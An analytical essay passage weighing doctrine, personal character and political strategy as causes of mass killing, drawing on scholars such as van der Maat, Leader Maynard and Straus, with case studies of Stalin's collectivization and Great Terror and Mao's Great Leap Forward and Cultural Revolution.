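The strongest objection to this view is that most communist, nationalist and religious governments never killed on anything like this scale. According to Wikipedia, the political scientist Alex Bellamy counted 38 mass killings by non-democratic states outside war since 1945, 14 of them by communist governments. That may well be more than their share, since most dictatorships were not communist, but the count leaves out communist governments that committed none.

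Death tolls varied widely within the communist world. *Communist Terror*, a page on a website that campaigns to remove the legacy of communism, lists 65 million deaths in China, 20 million in the Soviet Union, 2 million in Cambodia and 1 million in all of Eastern Europe. These figures are contested and include deaths from famine, planned or not. Still, Cambodia had about 8 million people and communist Eastern Europe about 100 million, so on this count the Khmer Rouge killed roughly one person in four and the Eastern European governments roughly one in a hundred.

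The gap depends partly on what counts as killing. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that deaths in slave labour camps are murder, because the state deliberately restricted supplies while forcing prisoners to do exhausting work. Counting such deaths makes Romania, for instance, look worse, but still not nearly as bad as Cambodia.

Governments with similar ideologies have behaved just as differently elsewhere. In the Indian state of Kerala, communists won an election in 1957, governed under the constitution and left when the central government dismissed them two years later. Communist Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979. António Salazar's nationalist dictatorship in Portugal tortured prisoners and fought long colonial wars, but never tried to exterminate a people. Saudi Arabia shares much of its puritan theology with Islamic State and discriminates against its Shia minority,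 but has not tried to wipe that minority out.

Defenders of the doctrinal view reply that the degree of certainty matters more than the creed. The philosopher Frank Chouraqui separates the content of a fanatical view (its values and projects) from its structure (how the fanatic understands what values are). Fanatics on opposite sides share this structure even though their values and projects differ. Katsafanas gives the example of Devon Arthurs, an American neo-Nazi who converted to Islam and remained just as ready to kill for his new creed. In 2017 he confessed to killing his two neo-Nazi roommates because neo-Nazis encourage violence against Muslims.

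Some of the communist cases fit this reply. The Khmer Rouge treated their party as infallible, but János Kádár came to tolerate doubters after he took over Hungary in 1956. He had several hundred people executed after that year's uprising, but by the early 1960s he was saying that whoever was not against the regime was with it, a position that leaves a party with far fewer enemies to kill. In China, where the killing fell steeply after Mao, a 2023 Pew Research Center analysis found that 40 per cent of Communist Party members believe in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with strict Marxism.

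But certainty alone cannot explain mass atrocity, since Katsafanas's peaceful true believers, among whom he counts Pope Francis, may be as certain as any terrorist. The content of a doctrine also matters, because some values are harder to hold fanatically. A person who holds freedom from coercion sacred will find it hard to force that value on anyone. Marxism-Leninism, by contrast, identifies an enemy class and gives one party the right to rule, so a communist who becomes certain has further reasons to kill.

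Certainty is also as hard to measure as character. To avoid circular reasoning, historians need evidence of it other than the killings, such as what a ruler wrote beforehand and whether he ever abandoned a failing policy. Even then, they may miss some fanatics. The philosopher Alessandra Tanesini disputes Katsafanas's view that fanaticism is always a failure of reason. She argues that fanatics choose their values through emotion, often shared with a group, or by trusting what others tell them is right. Such a person might support whatever his movement did without having firm opinions about its theory.

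The communist dictator Enver Hoxha is a difficult case for this explanation, even though there is good evidence that he was certain of his doctrine. He ruled Albania for four decades, broke in turn with Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and China, accusing each of betraying Marxism-Leninism, outlawed religion and repeatedly purged his own party. By the usual estimates, his regime executed between 5,000 and 6,000 people, in a country whose population grew from about one million to nearly three million. That is a terrible record, but in proportion to population it is a small fraction of the Khmer Rouge's. Hoxha had certainty, enemies and absolute power, so something else must have limited the killing.

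A ruler who killed less than others with the same creed may have been able to get what he wanted without more killing. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino, in *Final Solutions*, treats mass killing as a strategy that leaders use to achieve their most important goals and remove threats to their power. This would explain why rulers with the same creed killed on such different scales, but it doesn't explain where the goals and threats came from. The Wilson Quarterly's review of the book objects that Jews threatened Germany's survival only in Hitler's fantasies.

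## Whether ideology causes mass killing or excuses it

A ruler may also kill for a practical reason and find a doctrine to justify it afterwards. On this view, he uses mass killing to keep power or win a war, and talk of racial or class enemies makes it seem respectable. He need not be a fanatic or a sadist, only callous enough to kill people for these ends.

Valentino, who sees mass killing as a strategy, comes close to this position. In his account, a small group of political or military leaders usually starts the killing, often without the active support of society. The strategic motive is easiest to see in wars against guerrillas, such as those in Guatemala and Soviet-occupied Afghanistan. Guerrillas depend on villagers for food and recruits, so an army that cannot find the guerrillas attacks the villagers.

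For communist and ethnic killings, though, Leader Maynard (2014), in *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, reads Valentino as saying that ideology is a real motive for the leaders rather than just an excuse, while most of the public goes along out of conformity, self-interest or fear.

### Killing outsiders to defeat rivals

The political scientist Eelco van der Maat, in *Genocidal Consolidation* (2020), proposes a motive for mass killing that does not require the leader to hold any ideology. In about 40 per cent of the episodes of mass violence he examined, governments killed people in territory they already controlled securely. This is puzzling because armies that kill civilians to weaken guerrillas do so where the guerrillas are strong.

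In many of these episodes the regime was also purging its own top ranks. Either policy alone is dangerous for a ruler, because a purge can provoke a coup, while indiscriminate killing drives survivors to take up arms and may bring in foreign armies. A leader who only wanted to carry out his doctrine would do better to remove his rivals first and start the mass killing once he was safe.

Van der Maat argues that the killing helps the leader remove his rivals. A strong rival has his own officers and officials, who would unite and fight back if the leader attacked him directly. So the leader arms militias outside the regular army and sends them against an ethnic, religious or class group that has no share in power. Every local police chief and governor then has to decide how to respond. A chief who protects the victims reveals himself as an opponent, and the leader can kill or replace him. Many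 others stand aside because the militias are not attacking them and resisting could get them killed. The rival needed these men to fight for him, and once he has lost them, the leader can purge him.

Van der Maat's main example is Rwanda in 1994. The leaders of the Hutu majority had already split into hardliners and reformists when assassins killed President Juvénal Habyarimana in April, and his death turned their rivalry into open fighting. For three days the army, under reformist command, exchanged gunfire and artillery fire with the hardliners' Presidential Guard in and around the capital. Meanwhile the Interahamwe, militias that recruited among the poor, were killing members of the Tutsi minority. They killed mostly by day and in public, and they ordered the Hutu they met to join them. Hutu who sheltered Tutsi had to kill them or be killed as traitors.

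Resistance was strongest where the reformists governed, and some officials there organised local people against the killers. But as the hardliners won neighbouring districts, militias from those districts were free to move in. The remaining officials gave way, fled or died. Within two weeks the hardliners controlled the whole Hutu state and had purged the reformist army command and regional governors.

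### The evidence from coups and purges

To test the theory, van der Maat listed every leader since 1945 who had begun killing at least 10,000 civilians a year. He found 31 episodes, 19 of which were campaigns against guerrillas. Mao accounts for three of the other 12. Van der Maat then looked for signs of rivalry in non-democratic countries between 1950 and 2004, using coups, failed coups and rumours of coups.

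Six of the twelve killings followed signs of rivalry. Killings began in about 2 per cent of the country-years with such signs and in about 0.3 per cent of the rest. For a typical regime, he estimated that rivalry raised the yearly risk from almost nothing to 0.6 per cent. For a large country with active guerrillas, such as Indonesia before 1998, he estimated that it raised the risk from 1 to 5.6 per cent, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 1 to 18 per cent. He found no reliable link between rivalry and killing in campaigns against guerrillas.

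Regimes purged powerful insiders in half of the years in which they were carrying out this kind of killing (22 of 44), compared with 13 per cent of other years. The same leaders purged such rivals in only 3 of the 87 years in which they were not killing on this scale. If they were simply violent men, we would expect them to have purged more often in those years too.

Mass killing also seems to have benefited these leaders. Van der Maat compared ten of them with 357 others who had faced similar dangers, and found that the ten were less likely to suffer a violent death or imprisonment within five years. They also seemed less likely to lose power to people inside the regime, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

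These findings make it hard to treat mass killing as simply a madman's project, but they do not show that the rivalry came first in every case. In 1959 Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, after Peng criticised the Great Leap Forward. Mao's policy had caused that quarrel, so the need to get rid of Peng can hardly explain the policy. The Leap's place in the data is also doubtful, since van der Maat's definition requires intentional violence against civilians.

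Doctrine could also explain why purges and mass killing happen together. A ruler who believes that traitors in the party are working with enemies outside it will attack both at once. Van der Maat replies that even a believer who valued his life would deal with his rivals first, but this assumes the believer thinks the outside enemy can wait.

The data include 292 country-years with signs of rivalry, and no such killing began in 286 of them. Most threatened dictators evidently deal with rivals in other ways, so something besides rivalry must explain why a few choose massacre. Van der Maat calls his theory agnostic about ideology and suggests that ideology might steer the killers or limit the options a leader considers.

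### Killing as security policy

Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* is in large part a reply to scholars who explain mass killing without ideology. He agrees with them that mass killing is a strategy, but he doubts that circumstances alone can make it look like a good one. In Guatemala, for example, the army's massacres of Maya villagers led many Maya to join the guerrillas. During the First World War, the Ottoman government feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia. Most Armenians did not, and the government had milder ways to guard against a revolt. Other empires had similar worries about their minorities but did not try to annihilate them. Genocide made sense to Ottoman leaders only because of what they already believed about Armenians.

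Those beliefs were mostly about security. Leader Maynard thinks earlier writers overemphasized utopian goals and intense hatred. In his account, people who promote mass killing want to defend the state and punish its enemies, as most governments do, but they have come to see unarmed civilians as the enemy. During the mass violence against Myanmar's Rohingya Muslims in 2017, the administrator of a village that kept Muslims out called them violent, though he had never met one. He thanked Facebook for giving him "the true information".

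Few of those involved need to be zealots. Some half believe the ideology or have never thought to question it. Others do not believe it but go along because their superiors and neighbours expect them to. Social pressure can push people towards almost anything, so ideology is still needed to explain why a policeman in Rwanda was under pressure to hunt Tutsi rather than, say, guard a bridge.

In the 2014 article, Leader Maynard identifies six ways in which ideologies justify atrocities.

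| Mechanism | What people come to believe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | The victims are less than human | General von Trotha, who commanded the German forces in the Herero genocide, said that no war could be humane "against nonhumans" |
| Guilt-attribution | The victims have committed great crimes | Hutu killers recalled thinking "all Tutsis at fault for our constant troubles" |
| Threat-construction | The victims are dangerous | Suharto's government in Indonesia called its targets "gangs of security disruptors" |
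| Deagentification | Nobody really chose the killing | The Nazi official Martin Bormann said that the struggle for existence goes on "whether we like it or not" |
| Virtuetalk | Killing shows good character | Bolsheviks heard that they should throw their "bourgeois humanitarianism out of the window" |
| Future-bias | Huge future benefits outweigh the deaths | A Soviet citizen recalled being "ready for any sacrifice" to create a communist society |

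None of these requires total certainty or is confined to dictatorships. Leader Maynard (2014), in *Ideologies and Mass Violence*, applies the same six to the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War. He defines ideology broadly, as any distinctive political worldview, so liberal democracies have ideologies just as the Khmer Rouge did. His work therefore supports the claim that ideas matter well, but the claim that fanaticism matters much less well. He accepts that true believers play a part, especially among political leaders.

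### Excuses that people need before they act

Scholars who call an ideology a rationalisation usually mean that it did not cause the killing. That follows only if the killing would have gone ahead without it. Suppose a president fears that his defence minister will depose him. He has no strong opinion about the country's ethnic minority, but he decides to have militias massacre it to break the minister's hold on the provinces. The country has 100 district police chiefs, and the plan will work only if at least 60 of them let the militias in. Twenty would do so for money or promotion. Another fifty would do so only if they thought the minority was preparing an uprising. The other thirty would refuse regardless.

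The president wins over seventy chiefs with a story about an uprising, and the massacre goes ahead. The story is an excuse, because he does not believe it and would have left the minority alone if he had trusted his minister. It is also a cause, because without it he would have won over only twenty chiefs and his plan would have failed. His fear of the minister is a cause too, and since the massacre required both, neither is the one real cause.

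If the president had needed only fifteen chiefs, however, bribes would have been enough and the story would have made no difference. Leader Maynard makes a stronger claim than this example supports. He holds that several combinations of conditions can lead to mass killing, but that every one of them includes an ideological justification.

How much ideology matters depends partly on how easily governments can find people who will kill without it. The psychologist James Waller has written that groups intent on mass murder are never short of willing executioners. Leader Maynard answers that states can always find some but cannot always find enough. He points to Iran in 1979 and Egypt in 2011 as evidence that security forces may refuse to attack civilians or even turn against their rulers. In van der Maat's own theory, ideology gives militiamen a "moral incentive" and identifies their targets,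 but they also get loot and status. Nobody knows how many would have killed for loot and status alone.

An excuse that people hear only after they have killed can still cause later deaths, because mass killing usually requires the same people to kill repeatedly. A militiaman who shot a family on Monday may be too sickened to kill again on Tuesday unless someone persuades him that he was defending his village.

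If a story about crime or disease would also have won over the fifty chiefs, they needed some justification, but the content of the doctrine mattered little. The content would matter much more if they believed in the uprising only because schools and newspapers had called the minority disloyal for a generation. The president could then use a belief he had not created, and a president in a neighbouring country without that history might have failed.

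The president in the massacre case is a cynic, although his police chiefs sincerely believe they are preventing a revolt. Evidence that a doctrine was essential to a killing is therefore not evidence that the ruler believed it.

### Telling belief from pretext

Van der Maat suggests that a ruler whose beliefs made him indifferent to danger would kill whether or not he had strong rivals, and would lose power violently more often than other rulers. The leaders in the data do not fit this description well. But a fanatic can also be careful, so the fact that Mao outlasted all his rivals is weak evidence about whether he believed in class struggle.

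A ruler who kills only to defeat rivals has no reason to continue once they are gone, but one who believes in the ideology does. In Rwanda, the hardliners had won their power struggle with the reformists within two weeks, yet the genocide continued until Tutsi-led rebels defeated the hardliners in July. The power struggle cannot easily explain the killing in those later months. The political scientist Scott Straus has argued that the leaders turned to mass violence in a desperate attempt to win the war against the rebels. That motive is also strategic, but it makes sense only if unarmed Tutsi villagers count as part of the enemy, which the leaders either believed or needed others to believe.

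Leader Maynard finds that the main justifications for mass killing typically existed before the violence, so rulers did not just invent them afterwards. But a cynical ruler could have adopted an old doctrine because it was useful, which is why private remarks are better evidence of what a ruler believed than the date the doctrine appeared.

Testimony from ordinary killers is most credible when it does not help the witness. A man on trial usually gains by saying that he was afraid to disobey, but one former member of a Nazi police battalion said that it had never occurred to him to evade the order because he had believed the propaganda about Jewish guilt.

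All this evidence comes from places where mass killing happened, and van der Maat warns that judging a ruler's radicalism by his death toll is circular. Straus's work on African states avoids both problems by examining what leaders said long before a crisis and including countries that avoided genocide. His 2015 book *Making and Unmaking Nations* compares Rwanda and Sudan with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal. The last three also went through armed conflict, but their governments did not try to destroy a whole group.

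Straus traces much of the difference to founding narratives, his term for the stories early leaders told about whom the state belonged to. Rwanda's first presidents presented it as the state of the Hutu majority. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who led Côte d'Ivoire for its first three decades, described a country of many peoples who settled disputes by talking. When war came, Rwandan leaders could more easily treat an entire minority as the enemy. Straus also considers restraints that have little to do with ideas, such as the damage mass violence would do to an economy.

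Van der Maat accepts that this answers the charge of circularity but objects that a single founding narrative leaves leaders many policies to choose from. Leaders may still choose according to their interests, as when Pol Pot took rice from a region where a rival faction was strong.

Côte d'Ivoire is also a useful test of how easily a ruler can supply a new doctrine when he needs one. In the 1990s Houphouët-Boigny's successor, Henri Konan Bédié, promoted "ivoirité", an idea of true Ivorian identity that cast many northerners as foreigners. This served his interests because his chief rival, Alassane Ouattara, drew much of his support from the north. Soldiers overthrew Bédié in 1999, and two civil wars followed in which both sides murdered civilians, but no government tried to exterminate the northerners. The older idea of a country for many peoples may have restrained these governments, but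 so may the French and United Nations troops who were there for most of the fighting.

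## Stalin and Mao: personal character or Marxist-Leninist doctrine

Stalin and Mao each ruled for about a quarter of a century and professed Marxism-Leninism throughout, but they killed in bursts. *“The Lists” of Extrajudicial Convictions in the Period 1937-1938* (Rachinsky, 2019) reports that Soviet bodies passed only about 1,200 political death sentences a year in 1935 and 1936. In the next two years they shot more than 680,000 people. The ruler and the doctrine were the same in both periods, so something else must help to explain the change. Doctrine may also be the better explanation for one episode and character for another.

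### Collectivization and the famine of 1932–33

In the 1920s the Bolsheviks ran the cities and owned heavy industry, but peasants still farmed for themselves and sold grain on the market. Lenin had allowed this in 1921 as a temporary retreat. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) discusses Stephen Kotkin's biography of Stalin in *Stephen Kotkin on Stalinism as (Mostly) Politics & (Lessly) Psychopathology*. He argues that the party could not accept this arrangement permanently, because communists wanted to eradicate capitalism everywhere, including the village market and the private blacksmith's forge, and more than 85 per cent of the population lived in the countryside. In the Hoover Institution interview *Why Does Joseph Stalin Matter*, Kotkin explains that if capitalism meant markets and private property, then building socialism meant replacing them with planning and collective or state property.

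Other Bolsheviks held this doctrine but drew different conclusions. Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theorist, wanted peasants to move into cooperatives gradually. Leon Trotsky's supporters wanted to tax the richer peasants harder to pay for industry, but they had not proposed forcing the whole peasantry into collective farms within a few years. Kotkin therefore gives Stalin himself a large role, even though he emphasizes conviction. At the end of his first volume, published in 2014, he puts the chance of forced, wholesale collectivization without Stalin at close to zero.

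In 1930 and 1931 the Soviet state deported about 1.8 million people as kulaks, its term for richer peasants. Many other peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. The government kept collecting grain when harvests fell. Bernstein writes in *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* that meeting the delivery quota, whatever the conditions, became the "first commandment" for rural officials. At least five million people died in the famine, most of them in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia. Scholars dispute whether such deaths count as intentional killing, but Stalin certainly increased their number by continuing to export grain and by ordering the police, in January 1933, to stop hungry peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban.

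Stalin's letters from 1932 and 1933 sound like those of a believer. In July 1932 he wrote to his deputy Lazar Kaganovich proposing the death penalty for stealing collective-farm property. He argued that capitalism had defeated feudalism by making private property sacred, so socialism had to make public property sacred. He did not need this theory to persuade Kaganovich, who would have supported the proposal anyway. The following spring the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to him about officials who were torturing peasants to find hidden grain. Stalin sent food to Sholokhov's district, but replied that its farmers had been waging a quiet war against Soviet power.

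That reply fits Arendt's account of a ruler who cannot blame his theory and so blames the people it has failed. It does not look like sadism, since a man who enjoyed the hunger would hardly have sent food, but it shows how little he cared about other people's suffering. Tucker's theory adds a motive not found in Marx. According to Kirkus Reviews, Tucker saw Stalin as a traditional Russian despot who, like Ivan the Terrible and Peter the Great, used force to remake the country from above. The best reading of this episode is probably Kotkin's, that Stalin took his goal from doctrine and was unusually willing to pursue it however much the peasants suffered.

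### The Great Terror

The purge of the elite is the best-known part of the Terror. According to Gregory, in *The Great Terror*, the police arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 party congress and executed 848. But the elite were a tiny fraction of the victims. Most were workers and peasants, and many of them died under a single order.

On 3 July 1937 Stalin sent a secret telegram that gave 65 regions five days to list the returned kulaks and criminals they proposed to shoot. Over the next four weeks he met Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the political police (the NKVD), fifteen times. Yezhov then issued Order No. 00447, which named nine groups of enemies, including former kulaks, priests, ex-officers of the anti-Bolshevik armies and members of banned parties. Gregory points out that people could qualify as enemies simply because of who they were, including those who had already served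 a sentence.

Yezhov gave each region two quotas, one for executions and one for camp sentences of eight to ten years. The quotas totaled 75,950 executions and about 193,000 camp sentences in four months, or roughly 880 executions every working day. NKVD officers tortured prisoners until they confessed and named others. A panel of three officials, called a troika, then sentenced the prisoners without seeing them. On 9 October 1937 the Leningrad troika sentenced 658 people to death.

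Regional officials could ask Moscow for higher quotas, and many did. Gregory notes that factory managers rarely asked for a higher production plan, but that regional leaders feared a modest request for executions would make them look slack or even disloyal. The operation ran for fifteen months, and the police shot nearly 400,000 people under it, according to Orton (2023), in *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)*. Gregory gives 681,000 for this order alone, but that is close to the official total for the whole Terror, which *Great Purge* puts at 681,692 executions and which included separate operations against Soviet Poles, Germans, Latvians and other minorities. Khlevniuk (2015), in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up*, cites a later check of police records that raises the number of death sentences to 740,000.

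Stalin dealt with more prominent victims himself. Yezhov's staff sent him lists of names, usually with no other details, sorted into a first category to be shot and a second to be sent to a camp for ten years. Rachinsky counts 43,634 names on the lists of 1937 and 1938. Of the 383 lists that survive from 1936–38, Stalin signed 357. He and his colleagues crossed out some names and wrote "wait" beside others. A military court then gave defendants a hearing of five to ten minutes and almost always imposed the sentence on the list, but 540 former police officers got no hearing.

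Approving tens of thousands of deaths in this way takes extreme callousness, but a sadist would want to see or at least hear about the suffering. Sebag Montefiore writes in *The Executioner* that Stalin never attended torture or executions. In one well-known story, his bodyguard Karl Pauker acted out the last moments of the old Bolshevik Grigory Zinoviev, who had begged for his life, and Stalin laughed so hard that he had to signal Pauker to stop. The story would be good evidence of sadism if true, but it comes from a defector, Alexander Orlov, who was not in the room. Stalin's own notes on police reports are better evidence. On one he told the police to beat a prisoner, Józef Unszlicht, for failing to name Polish agents region by region. That is cruel, but he gave a practical reason for it and seems to have thought there were agents to name.

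### Stalin's orders or the party's panic

The American historian J. Arch Getty gives less weight to both Stalin's character and his beliefs. With Rittersporn and Zemskov, he helped to establish the scale of the repression by publishing the first count of victims based on the archives, in *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-war Years*. He sees the regime as frightened and badly organised. In his account, Stalin planned contested elections under the new constitution of 1936, which gave former kulaks the vote. Regional party secretaries feared that they would lose, so they pressed Stalin to drop the contested elections and let them kill their potential opponents.

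Khlevniuk, a Russian historian who has worked on these archives for decades, finds no evidence that Stalin meant to allow real competition, and does not think the secretaries could have forced him to act. By July 1937, 24 of the 58 secretaries who ran republics and regions had lost their posts, and most of those had been arrested and shot. Eleven more lost their posts that month, and almost all the rest by the end of the year. Getty's main piece of evidence is a decision of 28 June 1937 that allowed mass executions in Western Siberia, which he attributes to pressure from the regional leader, Robert Eikhe. But Moscow had begun the campaign there before Eikhe asked for it. On 2 June, Yezhov's deputy had told the local police chief to uncover a large underground network in the region.

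Khlevniuk argues that the police worked mainly from their own card files and from confessions they had extracted. He disputes the view of some historians that ordinary people drove the Terror by denouncing their neighbours. In the Tomsk region, researchers found denunciations in fewer than 0.5 per cent of the case files they studied.

Khlevniuk's argument is more convincing. Stalin also ended the killing in November 1938 with one telegram, as the Hoover Institution's *What the ‘Great Terror’ Taught Autocrats* recounts, and blamed the excesses on the police. This is hard to reconcile with the view that he was at the mercy of his subordinates. Fear inside the party still contributed to the death toll, because frightened officials asked for higher quotas. But Stalin had created much of that fear, and he decided which requests to grant.

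It is less certain why Stalin began in 1937. Khlevniuk favours the threat of war as the explanation. Germany had remilitarised the Rhineland in March 1936 and signed a pact with Japan that November. A civil war had also begun in Spain, where the term "fifth column" was first used for hidden enemies behind the lines. In June 1937 Stalin told his military council that the generals he had just arrested "wanted to make a second Spain in the USSR". Getty objects that Order 00447 does not mention a foreign threat, but the operations against Poles and Germans explicitly targeted supposed foreign agents. Getty quotes only the part of Bukharin's last letter to Stalin that connects the purge with the "transition to democracy". Khlevniuk points out that Bukharin put the approach of war first.

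Governments need not be Marxist to fear invasion, and many have interned minorities in wartime. But doctrine helps to explain why Stalin saw a village priest or a former kulak as a likely ally of Germany. According to an essay published by the History News Network, most Bolsheviks believed that earlier revolutions, from 1789 to 1871, had failed because their leaders did not prepare for what their enemies would do. The fear was therefore common in the party, yet no other Soviet leader ordered anything comparable to Stalin's response, even during the civil war, when enemy armies were on Soviet soil. Stalin's suspicion and vindictiveness explain more here than they do for collectivization.

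### What his private papers prove

Stalin's private papers, which became available in 2000, did not show the gap historians had expected between the public revolutionary and the private man, according to the History News Network essay. Kotkin told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that Stalin and other communists talked the same way behind closed doors as they did in public. This is strong evidence against the idea that Stalin used Marxism only as an excuse.

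Sheila Fitzpatrick, another historian of the period, cautions in *Just like that* (2018) that Stalin's public statements were often deliberately misleading, and that he shaped his personal archive so carefully that it is almost a work of art. But a curated archive should make him look good, and the surviving papers include his death lists and his orders to beat prisoners, so he apparently saw nothing in them to hide from later communists.

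A person can sincerely believe a doctrine and also have a psychological need to believe it. The New York Review of Books quotes Tucker's view that Leninism appealed to the young Stalin partly because it gave a lonely outlaw a community and a heroic idea of himself. If Tucker is right, Stalin could be a true believer and still take disagreement with the doctrine as a personal insult. Both explanations would then predict the same letters, so historians could not use any archive to tell which explanation was correct.

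### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao merged China's farms into huge communes and called for an enormous rise in output. Local officials competed to announce record harvests. According to Alexander's *The Great Famine*, the party reported 375 million tonnes of grain that December, twice the previous year's figure, and the country's leaders believed it. The state based its demands for grain on the false reports. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that between 1957 and 1959 the state increased the grain it took by 40 per cent while the harvest shrank by 13 per cent. Estimates of the deaths that followed range from 15 to 55 million, according to the encyclopedia article *Great Leap Forward*.

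Historians disagree about what Mao wanted. Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, in *Mao: The Unknown Story* (2005), describe a man who had no real ideals and cared only for power. They say he discovered a love of violence while watching peasants humiliate landlords in Hunan in 1927, and that it came from his character rather than from Leninist theory. In their account of the famine, he knowingly starved peasants to export food and pay for weapons. The political scientist Andrew Nathan complained in a review that many of the book's discoveries depend on sources other scholars cannot check.

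Frank Dikötter's *Mao's Great Famine* (2010) is based on firmer evidence, from provincial party archives. He estimates 45 million deaths, at least 2.5 million of them from beatings and torture. Dikötter shows that Mao kept pressing for grain after reports of starvation had reached him. He also quotes Mao telling a meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Critics who have read the minutes say that Mao was talking about cancelling half of the planned industrial projects so that the rest could get enough materials. If so, the remark is not evidence of what he thought of hungry peasants.

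Yang Jisheng, a retired journalist for the state news agency whose foster father starved to death in 1959, puts more blame on the system. His book *Tombstone* (2008) estimates 36 million deaths. He describes officials who behaved like slaves towards their superiors and like dictators towards those below them, so Mao's wishes grew harsher at each step down and bad news rarely travelled back up. Yang does not excuse Mao, who built the system and punished people who told him the truth. But a decent ruler in the same system would also have received false reports, at least for a while.

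Mao's doctor, Li Zhisui, recalled that Mao gave up meat for a time in 1960 because people were starving. Li also recalled that when a child acrobat fell and was badly hurt at a performance in Shanghai, Mao went on laughing and talking. Former members of Mao's staff dispute parts of Li's memoir. If both stories are true, Mao could make a gesture of solidarity with the hungry and be largely indifferent to an injured child, but neither story suggests that he took pleasure in pain.

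### Lushan

The strongest evidence that Mao's personality made the famine worse comes from July 1959, when the party's leaders met at Lushan. Mao had spent the spring telling officials to lower their targets and stop exaggerating. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, then sent him a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements before criticising its waste and false reporting. Much of the criticism repeated what Mao himself had been saying. Mao circulated the letter at the meeting, accused Peng of leading a clique against the party, and threatened to go to the countryside and raise a new army if the soldiers sided with Peng.

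The party then began a campaign against "right opportunists", and officials who had been moderating the Leap returned to radical policies. In the Chinese counties that He and Wu studied, the average death rate was between 10 and 13 per thousand before the Leap. It rose to 18 in 1959 and 28 in 1960, the year after Lushan, then fell to 16 in 1961.

Marxism-Leninism had not prevented Mao from retreating in the spring, and the doctrine was the same in the summer, but by then his colleague Peng had criticised him. Tucker's description of Stalin, who hated anyone who failed to confirm his greatness, would fit Mao's behavior here fairly well. Mao may also have suspected that Peng was working with Khrushchev, since Peng had just visited the Soviet bloc and Khrushchev publicly disparaged the idea of communes that same month. But Mao could have removed Peng for that and still reduced the grain quotas.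 He seems to have felt that continuing the retreat would mean admitting that Peng was right.

### Ambition and fear among officials

Mao relied on officials to collect the grain, and those in some provinces took far more than those in others. To test whether ambition could explain the difference, Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces by the rank of the official in charge. Some were full members of the party's Central Committee, while others were only alternate members. Promotion to full membership brought much greater power, status and privilege. Full members had less to hope for, because the next step was the Politburo, whose seats went almost entirely to veterans of the Long March and the guerrilla wars.

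If careers mattered, the alternates should have tried harder to impress Mao, and the data seemed to show that they did. The ratio of excess grain procurement was about 3 per cent higher in provinces run by alternates, which Kung and Chen estimated caused about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. Political rank alone accounted for 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate. *Careerists and Ideologues in China's Great Leap Famine* (2011) recounts that the result held after they allowed for local conditions and the leaders' individual traits, and that they saw it as a serious challenge to the belief that ideology makes officials radical.

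These numbers may be wrong. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors in its indicators and its reporting of the statistical models, serious enough to make the core findings unreliable. Kung and Chen say the original data are no longer available. Kung's follow-up, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), compared officials just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should have been alike in most other ways. The gap in grain procurement between these officials was three times the average gap between the two ranks. This design is better, but the study comes from one of the same researchers and covers the same few provincial leaders.

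The study of about 1,400 counties by He and Wu is stronger evidence, though for fear rather than ambition. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party and then punished nearly half a million people as "rightists", many of them government employees. He and Wu collected the number of victims in each county from local histories and compared it with grain and death records from 1954 to 1961. They classed a county as over-extracted if the state left less than 165 kilograms of grain per person per year, barely enough to live on.

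He and Wu estimate that a county with 226 purge victims was 11 percentage points more likely to suffer over-extraction than a county with 55, and that its death rate in a famine year was about 8 per cent higher, or 28 per thousand instead of 26. Officials in heavily purged counties also exaggerated their harvests more. Since these counties might have differed in other ways, He and Wu also used the timing of the communist conquest. Counties that the communists captured slightly later in the civil war had more purge victims in 1957 and more famine deaths.

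Ambitious or frightened officials probably made the famine worse, and they need not have been fanatics or sadists to do so. Their incentives explain why one county suffered more than another, but not why those incentives existed. Mao himself had made taking too much grain the way to please him, and had made it dangerous to tell the truth about the harvest.

### The Cultural Revolution

After the famine, Mao left daily government to Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping, who restored some private farming. In 1962 Liu told a conference of 7,000 officials that human error had caused most of the disaster. Four years later Mao called on students to attack "capitalist roaders" within the party and ordered the police not to restrain the students. In August and September 1966, Red Guards killed at least 1,700 people in Beijing, including many teachers.

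Roderick MacFarquhar and Michael Schoenhals, in *Mao's Last Revolution* (2006), take Mao's beliefs seriously. He had watched Khrushchev denounce Stalin and seek coexistence with the West, and he feared that China too would abandon the revolution after his death. They also show him misleading his colleagues, turning them against one another and welcoming violence to get the Cultural Revolution started. They report that late in life he told his staff, "The more people you kill, the more revolutionary you are." He may have meant it, or he may have wanted to shock them.

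Mao could have taken revenge on Liu with far fewer deaths. In August 1966 he had Liu demoted from second to eighth place in the leadership, and Liu was soon under house arrest. He died in prison in 1969 after his jailers denied him proper medical care. If Mao's only purpose had been to remove his rivals, he could have called off the Red Guards by the end of 1966. Instead he encouraged them to overthrow local governments across the country, and in 1967 he risked civil war. That is easier to explain if he believed the party as a whole was decaying. His treatment of Deng also suggests that he was not purely vindictive. Mao sent Deng to work in a tractor factory, refused to expel him from the party, and brought him back into government in 1973.

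Most of the killing took place later and far from Beijing. The sociologists Andrew Walder and Yang Su estimate from local histories that between 750,000 and 1.5 million people died in rural China, mostly from 1968 onwards. Soldiers, militias and new local authorities killed many more of them than students did, often while restoring order or hunting for imaginary conspiracies. These officials had learned during the Leap that it was dangerous to seem lukewarm. Doctrine explains why Mao started the Cultural Revolution better than it explains Stalin's Terror, but Mao's willingness to let others suffer for the experiment again came from his own character.

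### What happened when the rulers died

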